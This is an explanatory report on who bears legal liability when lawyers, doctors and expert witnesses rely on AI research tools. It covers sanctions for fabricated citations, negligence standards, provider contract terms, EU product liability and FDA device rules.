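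A lawyer who files false citations in England can expect a referral to the regulator, and the court will stop at public criticism only in exceptional circumstances. The court can also order the lawyer to pay wasted costs if improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused unnecessary expense. Contempt, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true. A lawyer who trusts a tool without checking it therefore mainly risks costs and discipline.

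### Penalties in 2026

At the lenient end, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up checking procedures at her firm (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026)). In Mississippi, both sides of a fee dispute filed invented citations. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district's federal courts for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. The largest American sum involving a lawyer in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, including the opponent's legal fees, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court held that deleting the fake cases but keeping the statements of law they supposedly supported did not correct the filing.

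Lying about AI errors in a filing makes the penalty worse. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), two immigration lawyers filed briefs with non-existent cases and misattributed quotations. They blamed typing mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was the cause, then admitted their brief writers had probably used it. ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that each received a $2,500 penalty and a six-month suspension from practice before the court. An Ontario lawyer also received a six-month suspension for filing non-existent cases from ChatGPT and then misleading the court and her regulator (Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026)).

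English judges were much more lenient with a senior Crown prosecutor. She had reviewed the decision to prosecute a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at 11, and her written record relied three times on a 2024 judgment, *R v J*, that does not exist. The High Court ruled on 29 October 2026. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but announced no action against her. They did not find that she had used AI. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer during an internet search, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The Crown Prosecution Service had admitted in July to putting AI-invented cases before the court in an extradition appeal.

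The invented citation did not help the boy because the judges asked only whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, and they found that the principles were sound. This was almost purely a test of accuracy. In *Kohls*, by contrast, the court excluded an expert's declaration even though his points may have been correct. The difference makes some sense because judges can look up the law themselves, but they rely on an expert's honesty and care for facts they cannot easily check.

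### What the hallucination database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of these cases, which had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Each decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must generally have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

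The total includes people representing themselves and lawyers with no recorded professional sanction. Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction. A British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has a similar mix. It provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to litigants without a lawyer.

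The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations passed unnoticed. Some entries on such lists may not involve AI at all. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations but did not determine where they came from, and the lawyer denied using generative AI to write the section containing them. A different tracker still listed the case as an AI incident (Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026)).

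Charlotin's quarterly figures fell during 2026 from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the latest figures will probably rise as older decisions are added. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter total, so at least 33 of the new entries must concern decisions from earlier quarters. The remaining fall could also mean that errors have become harder to notice.

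### Sanctioned filings from professional tools

At least one sanctioned filing came from a professional tool with access to a legal database. The lawyer in *Farris* had a staff member upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of an appeal brief. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every case in the disputed passages was real, but three quotations did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also said an earlier decision had reversed a longer sentence given for a leading role in a crime, when that decision had upheld it.

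The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline, even though he had no disciplinary record in 40 years and promptly admitted the errors. The opinion does not establish whether CoCounsel retrieved the two cases and misdescribed them or generated the descriptions from its training data, so it is better evidence about the product than about retrieval.

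Other legal products appear in the database. Of the American entries involving lawyers, 117 name a tool. Vaquill counted about 57 that mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 that mention a product sold to lawyers. These counts cannot show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how much lawyers use each kind and most entries don't identify the tool.

### When the client sues

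A client who loses money through a lawyer's unchecked research can sue for negligence, but false citations alone are not enough to win. In most American states the client has to prove a "case within a case", meaning that a competent lawyer would have won or settled for more. English courts can also compensate a client for losing a real chance of success.

In *Prososki v. Regan* (2026), Nebraska's Supreme Court struck out a brief full of fabricated authorities and dismissed the appeal, as Vaquill's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* recounts. In a malpractice suit, the client could easily prove the lawyer's breach. But to recover damages for the lost appeal, the client would also have to show that it had merit, even if AI errors caused the dismissal.

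### Three ways a doctor can go wrong

A doctor's liability for using AI depends on the ordinary law of negligence. Whether the tool was right is relevant to breach and causation but does not settle either question.

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with a sudden severe headache, and the doctor asks a RAG tool whether a scan can wait until morning. The tool wrongly answers that it can, and the doctor delays the scan. The doctor cannot defend the decision just by pointing to the tool, because the duty to the patient is personal. But the tool's error does not prove that the doctor was negligent. If a responsible body of emergency doctors would have waited on the same facts, an English court would probably find no breach under the Bolam test.

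Suppose the tool correctly recommends an immediate scan, the doctor rejects the advice, and a bleed is found later. The record of the recommendation is strong evidence for the patient, but a court should judge the decision on what the doctor knew at the time. The doctor may have had reason to doubt the advice, for example if the tool had recommended urgent scans for nearly every headache that week. A short note of the reasons, written when the decision was made, would help the doctor more than anything written after the bleed was found. The patient also has to show that an earlier scan would have changed the outcome.

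A doctor who never consulted the tool is the hardest to sue at present. Even by its maker's figures, most American physicians do not consult OpenEvidence daily, so a patient would struggle to prove that every competent doctor does. However, a defendant can sometimes be liable for omitting a useful precaution even if most others omit it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for not carrying working radios that would have received storm warnings, although few owners supplied them. A patient could make the same argument about AI once good evidence showed that a tool prevents harm, but the Kenyan trial did not establish this.

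No court appears to have decided whether a doctor was negligent for following, rejecting or ignoring an answer from a generative AI tool. Most malpractice claims settle, and those that reach trial do so years after the treatment.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how American juries might react. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 1,334 adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

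| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Rejecting a correct AI finding clearly hurt the radiologist's case, but the radiologist gained no significant protection when the AI had made the same mistake. When participants learned how often the AI's positive findings were false alarms, support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain bleed case. The fall in the cancer case was small and not significant.

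How a doctor uses the tool may also matter. In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health*, the same group described a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. About three-quarters of participants found against the radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Participants might also be less likely to find against a doctor who forms a view before consulting a RAG tool, but the researchers did not test this.

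In an experiment reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommended drug dose. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to depart from standard care gave doctors no comparable protection. This suggests that jurors may not consider it careless in itself to follow an AI's advice.

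None of these participants heard witnesses or deliberated with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. The radiology experiments also involved software that marks an image as normal or abnormal, whereas a RAG answer is a page of text with qualifications and citations, and the two sides could dispute what it recommended.

### Medical boards and associations

Medical regulators hold doctors responsible for how they use AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing authorities, advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The General Medical Council holds British doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Either position can support disciplinary action even if no patient was harmed.

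The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has a policy that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. This would not obviously help a doctor who uses a RAG tool, because the doctor still makes the decision after getting the tool's advice.

### Suing an expert witness

In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), the Supreme Court ended English expert witnesses' immunity from negligence claims by their own clients. A psychologist hired as an expert by an injured motorcyclist signed a joint statement with the opposing expert, and the statement badly damaged his case. He alleged that it did not reflect her views and that it forced him to settle for much less. The court held by five votes to two that he could sue her. Experts keep their immunity from defamation claims over their evidence, and the opposing party generally still cannot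 sue them for negligence.

A patient could sue their expert for relying on a misgrounded citation if cross-examination exposed the error and the patient's claim collapsed. The patient would have to prove that a competent expert would have checked the source, and that the claim had a real prospect of success without the mistake.

American states differ on whether clients can sue their own expert witnesses. In *Bruce v. Byrne-Stevens* (1989), Washington's Supreme Court held that immunity protected an engineer whose clients alleged that he had underestimated the cost of repairing their land. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a claim in *LLMD of Michigan v. Jackson-Cross* (1999), where an expert's calculation of lost profits contained a mathematical error and the trial judge struck out his testimony. The court held that an expert could be sued for carelessness in preparing an opinion, but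 not for the opinion itself. An unchecked AI citation looks more like the mathematical error, so a client might be able to sue over it in Pennsylvania but not in Washington.

Immunity does not prevent professional discipline. The English Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2006 in the case of Roy Meadow, a paediatrician who had given misleading statistics at a mother's murder trial, although it agreed that his conduct was not serious professional misconduct. English courts can also order experts to pay costs caused by a flagrant disregard of their duties. In *Thimmaya v Lancashire NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), a surgeon who could not explain the legal test for negligence at trial had to pay nearly £89,000. But in 2023 the High Court overturned an order of about £50,000 against a dentist, so an ordinary mistake is unlikely to be enough. An expert who never opened any of the sources in an AI-written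 report would be at much greater risk of a costs order.

### Is it fair to blame whoever signs?

Courts and regulators mostly hold the professional who signs the work responsible for it. This gives the injured person a clear defendant, gives the professional a reason to check the work, and avoids a long inquiry into which part of the software failed. But it works only if professionals can catch the errors, and the evidence on whether they can is discouraging.

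The lawyer in *Farris* worked on CoCounsel's draft for six hours and left all three false quotations in it. The Crown prosecutor's superior confirmed her decision six days later, and the invented case was discovered only after the boy's lawyers received the record. In Georgia, a trial court denied a new trial to a woman convicted of murder, using a prosecutor's brief that contained non-existent cases. The state's Supreme Court later vacated that order (Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026)). These are all failures that somebody eventually found, so we can't infer from them how often checking succeeds.

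In two controlled experiments, doctors were less accurate when they received wrong advice presented as coming from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training received advice from language models. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received error-free advice.

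Professionals do not always over-rely on AI. The Kenyan clinical officers, for example, seldom fully followed the model's advice on serious alerts. But rare errors may be especially easy to miss. In a 2005 study of visual search by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading is a different task, but a lawyer who has found 49 good citations in a row may well give the fiftieth less attention.

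The rule is fairer to lawyers and experts than to doctors. Under *Ayinde*, lawyers have to open the source rather than recognize an error from fluent text alone, and anyone can do and record this routine step. An expert can do the same before signing a report, but doctors often have no time for it during an appointment. The company that makes the tool and the hospital that supplies it and sets the length of appointments are better placed to reduce the risk of error.

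Some courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot and report fake citations in the other side's filings, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). Opposing lawyers have a motive to find such mistakes, but this second check fails when both sides trust similar tools, as in the Mississippi case.

### What insurance covers

American lawyers' professional insurance commonly excludes fines and sanctions, so a lawyer may have to pay a judge's penalty personally even if the insurer covers the client's negligence claim.

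Some insurers want to exclude AI-related claims altogether. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an exclusion for professional liability and some other policies that removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it could leave a lawyer without cover for a claim over bad advice just because AI had found one of the cases. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026, but those policies usually do not cover professional mistakes. Other insurers ask on their application forms whether a firm uses AI and has a written policy on it, and a careless answer could put the firm's cover at risk.

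English solicitors have more protection. Their regulator's minimum terms require insurers to cover civil liability from legal practice and permit only listed exclusions, which do not include AI. Patients treated in English NHS hospitals normally claim against the hospital trust, and a state-backed scheme pays the damages. That scheme does not cover the private reports that NHS doctors write as expert witnesses. Doctors who do this work need separate cover, and should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers research done with AI.

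## When the maker of the tool is liable or regulated

Professional rules and insurance mostly leave the cost of a wrong answer with the person who relied on it. Four legal routes could move some of that cost to the provider, the company that makes or sells the tool.

| Route | Who can use it | What they have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer, such as a law firm or hospital | The provider broke a promise | Providers promise little and cap what they pay |
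| Negligence | Someone to whom the provider owed a duty of care | Careless design, testing or warnings | Courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | Mainly a person with a physical injury | A defect that caused the injury | The answer may count as information and not as a product |
| Misleading advertising | Regulators, competitors and some customers | A false or unsupported claim | Vague praise is usually lawful |

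### What the contracts promise

LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) warns that the company's AI may be inaccurate and makes users responsible for verifying its output. Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) promises that services will materially match their documentation, but not that they will be free of errors. In January 2026 the company added separate terms for its legal AI, *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026), which do not promise accuracy either.

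The terms for clinical tools are even stricter. Doximity, a professional network for American health workers, offers a clinical assistant called Doximity Ask. Under Doximity's *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree not to use its AI tools for clinical decision support or to diagnose or treat anyone. OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) describes the service as educational and informational.

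| Provider | Most it will pay | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | Direct damages or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | Denies liability for any loss from errors or omissions |
| Thomson Reuters | 12 months' charges for the service | Excludes indirect losses and lost profits |
| Doximity | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | Denies responsibility for injury or death |
| OpenEvidence | $100 in total | Denies liability for injury or death, and users must cover claims arising from their use |

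Suppose a law firm pays $12,000 a year for a research tool, and a citation that doesn't support the tool's claim costs the firm $400,000. If the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the firm would recover at most $12,000, or 3% of its loss. A doctor who uses Doximity Ask for free could recover no more than $100.

Other providers use similar wording. EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions* does not warrant the accuracy of AI content, and Luminance's *AI and legal disclaimer* offers a legal product "as is". A buyer therefore can't easily find better standard terms by changing supplier, although a large hospital or law firm may be able to negotiate its own.

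Courts do not enforce every clause that limits liability. American courts generally uphold liability caps between businesses, but many make exceptions for fraud or gross negligence. Under English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A patient who never accepted the terms is generally not bound by them.

### What the marketing promises

Doximity advertises "clinical answers you can actually trust", including differential diagnoses and drug doses, and suggests using its tool's slower mode when evaluating intensive-care patients. This is hard to reconcile with Doximity's terms, which forbid using the tool to diagnose or treat. In *Why Protégé*, LexisNexis tells litigators that its current assistant is "verified by design", but its contract leaves verification to them.

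Some marketing is more careful. In *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* (Mullie, 2026), Doximity's head of clinical AI questions the industry's claims of perfect scores and no hallucinations. LexisNexis' *Legal AI citation integrity* claims that citations are real and link to the source. Neither that claim nor the company's earlier "hallucination-free" slogan promises that the source supports the statement.

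Benchmark claims can also mislead without being false. Doximity announced that it had ranked first for safety on NOHARM, a Stanford–Harvard test of harm from clinical AI. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claims first place for a rival and calls it the most accurate and complete. Both claims may be true if they concern different measures or versions of the test.

In 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over an accuracy claim for its software, which summarised hospital patients' records. The company had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain such figures in future.

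The US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay in 2025. According to the commission, the company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Neither case decided whether a particular wrong answer had harmed anyone. The two cases suggest that a provider takes a bigger legal risk by publishing an error rate it cannot support than by calling its product trustworthy.

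### Suits over wrong answers

No court appears to have held the maker of a legal research or clinical evidence tool liable for a wrong answer. The closest decisions involve general chatbots.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT, summarising a lawsuit for a journalist, falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits. It also found no negligence, and no recoverable damages because the journalist had not believed the claim. These reasons would help a provider less if a doctor had believed a cited answer from a product sold as trustworthy.

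In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Illinois. It alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and then helped her draft many baseless filings. The insurer wants compensation for the cost of responding and accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, among other things. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits. The lawsuit is unusual because the alleged victim is the user's opponent, who never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

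An injured American patient would probably bring a product liability claim, and would first have to show that the software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of a reference book. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails might also be a product.

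A provider would compare its tool to the mushroom book, and the patient would compare it to the charts. The patient has the better argument when the software itself creates the error, for example by attaching a time limit for head injuries to a question about sudden headaches. The comparison with the book is stronger if the tool accurately repeats a mistake in a published guideline. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida made a related distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought after a teenager's suicide. She allowed product claims to proceed where they concerned the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed that reasoning.

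### The European Union's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). Injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025, so LexisNexis expects the directive to remain the main EU standard for claims over defective AI.

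The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*). Its application to a tool that went on sale in 2025 and has changed every month since is unclear, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new. A major change of model could bring an older tool within the rules, but a routine addition to the corpus probably would not. Courts will have to decide which changes are substantial.

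A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily make a product defective. A court would consider foreseeable use, how the company presented the product, and the product's ability to learn after sale. A company that advertises dependable answers about drug doses raises the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. A warning to check every answer lowers that level, but perhaps not by much if the company also advertises that the tool saves doctors the time of checking.

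The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a RAG product, this could include the retrieved passages, the model version and the company's own error tests. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The provider fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
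- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a causal link if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If the technology's complexity still makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The provider can rebut all these presumptions. An invented drug dose might count as an obvious malfunction, but a misgrounded citation is less obvious, so a patient would more likely need disclosure or the rule on complexity.

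### Whose losses count

The directive covers a patient's injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and the lost earnings and care costs that result from it. It does not cover a law firm's financial loss, because it protects only natural persons (human beings, not companies). A lawyer who practises alone is a natural person, but their claim would still fail because the directive does not cover financial loss on its own. A claim by a client whose lawsuit collapsed over an invented case would fail for the same reason.

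The law firm must therefore rely on its contract or on a negligence claim under national law. This difference has a practical justification, though it seems harsh because a lost lawsuit can ruin a client as thoroughly as an injury. One error in a legal database could affect thousands of transactions, and a provider could not easily insure against financial losses of unknown size. Lawyers, unlike unconscious patients, can also protect themselves by buying insurance and checking citations before filing.

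Even for injuries, providers have one strong argument, which is that the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old rules that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

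A generated answer falls between the newspaper column and the software. The best reading is probably that a provider is responsible for what its software does to the sources, such as retrieving the wrong passage or misstating the right one, but not for an error already in a guideline. On that reading, faithfulness would matter to liability as well as to accuracy. The patient would need the retrieved passages to show which kind of error occurred.

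### When clinical software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 statute exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and studies.
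3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA's January 2026 revision of the guidance keeps this statutory test. The FDA now also tolerates software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Tools that advise patients directly still count as devices.

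The fourth condition matters most for RAG. The FDA recommends that developers describe their method, data and validation in plain language, and identify missing patient information. In its view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because the professional has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to over-rely on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision is time-critical. A tool designed to decide whether a patient with a sudden severe headache needs an immediate scan would very probably be a device. A tool that answers general questions about headache guidelines might not be, even though an emergency doctor could ask it whether that patient needs a scan.

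A provider's disclaimer does not settle whether the FDA regulates its tool. Vera Health's *Terms of Use* (2026) compares its clinical product to a "smart library" and denies that it generates diagnoses or treatment recommendations. But the FDA can infer a product's intended use from advertising and other evidence as well as from its terms. Doximity's ban on clinical decision support would carry limited weight if the FDA concluded that the company promotes the tool for that use.

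### Do citations let a doctor review the basis?

Two of the FDA's examples suggest that citations help but are not enough. Both involve software that ranks drugs using a database of clinical studies. The cancer version, which is exempt, identifies the full study reports, summarises their strength, and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression version is a device because it neither makes the full reports available nor identifies the closest studies. A link to a paper that the doctor cannot open might therefore not be enough. Doximity advertises full-text access to more than 2,000 journals, which would help it on this point.

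The guidance does not address citations that fail to support the recommendation. A provider could argue that occasional errors do not matter because the statutory test is what the software is *intended* to enable. Even a citation that does not support the recommendation allows some review, since a doctor who opens the source can discover the mistake.

That argument is reasonable for rare errors but weak for common ones. If a provider's own tests show that many citations do not support their claims, it can hardly argue that the citations are a dependable way to review the answer. More fundamentally, the condition refers to the *basis* of the recommendation, but a model may cite text it never received, as most models often did in the German oral cancer study. A doctor who reads such a source is reviewing a justification for the recommendation rather than its actual basis.

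The condition would work better if the FDA asked for access to the retrieved passages and for citation precision, measured by people on realistic questions.

Device status also affects lawsuits. When the FDA has approved a high-risk device through its strictest process, federal law blocks many state claims over its design (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008). Makers of software outside the device rules avoid FDA review but do not get that protection.

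### Courts' tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The list also includes similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, but not purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments.

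The classification depends on the intended user. A RAG system is probably high-risk if a judge uses it to research the standard of care, but it falls outside this category if the hospital's lawyer uses it for the same research, because the lawyer acts for a party rather than the court. The same is true if a party's hired expert uses it. Use by a court-appointed expert in Germany is harder to classify, because the expert arguably works on the court's behalf. A technical adviser would raise the same difficulty if an EU country had Japan's system.

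The distinction makes sense for the same reason that Japan's ban on using private knowledge applies to judges but not to the parties. But it leaves a gap, because a judge may adopt a party's AI-assisted argument that the other side could not afford to check.

A high-risk system needs risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not require that both parties be able to read the system's sources, so a system could comply with the Act and still not meet the Japanese proposal. A system on the list can fall outside the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A court that adapts a general product for judicial research may take on the provider's duties.

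These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment. The AI Act gives an injured person no right to damages, but breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the presumption of a defect under the product liability directive. Because of the delay, patients cannot use a breach of these duties in this way until the later dates.

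### One injury, three possible defendants

Suppose that in 2027 a woman arrives at a hospital with a sudden severe headache. The doctor asks a RAG tool whether a scan can wait until morning. The tool answers that it can, citing a real guideline that covers only headaches that come on gradually. The doctor does not open the guideline. The woman has a bleed in the brain overnight and is left disabled, and specialists agree that an immediate scan would have prevented this. (The case is invented.)

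| Defendant | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Liable without proof of carelessness if the tool was defective | Possibly liable for a defect or negligence, if the court treats the tool as a product or finds a duty of care |
| Hospital | Liable under national law for its staff or for poor organisation | Often liable for employees, and perhaps for choosing or introducing the tool carelessly |
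| Doctor | Liable under national law for substandard care, though some countries direct claims to the hospital | Liable for malpractice if a competent doctor would have scanned at once |

If the provider is based in the EU and launched the tool there in January 2027, the woman can ask the court to order disclosure of the passages that the search returned. They may show that the tool found the right guideline and misapplied it, which is strong evidence that the software was at fault. The provider would reply that it told doctors to check the sources. That might persuade the court that the product was not defective, but if it finds a defect, neither the doctor's carelessness nor a liability cap in the provider's terms reduces what the provider owes the patient. The provider can then seek a contribution from the hospital or the doctor under national law.

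If the hospital had substantially modified the tool, for instance by replacing the search system and the corpus, it might count as the manufacturer of the modified product and so be in the same position as the provider.

In the United States, the woman's simplest claim is against the doctor and the hospital, because malpractice law is familiar and neither can argue that a medical decision is just information. The tool's maker would argue that the tool's answer resembles a reference book and that a trained doctor stood between the tool and the patient. Many states let drug and device makers meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor. This defence is weaker if the warning was vague or the complaint is about the design.

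Suppose a jury awards $2 million and finds the doctor 50% responsible, the hospital 20% and the provider 30%. In some states, each defendant pays only its own share, so the provider owes $600,000. In others, the woman can collect the full amount from the hospital, which then has to recover their shares from the other two.

If the doctor had accepted terms like OpenEvidence's, the provider could then ask the doctor to repay its $600,000, because users promise to cover claims that result from their use of the service. The request might well fail, because many courts read such promises narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence. If it succeeded, the doctor would owe $1.6 million, and malpractice policies often exclude liability taken on only by contract.
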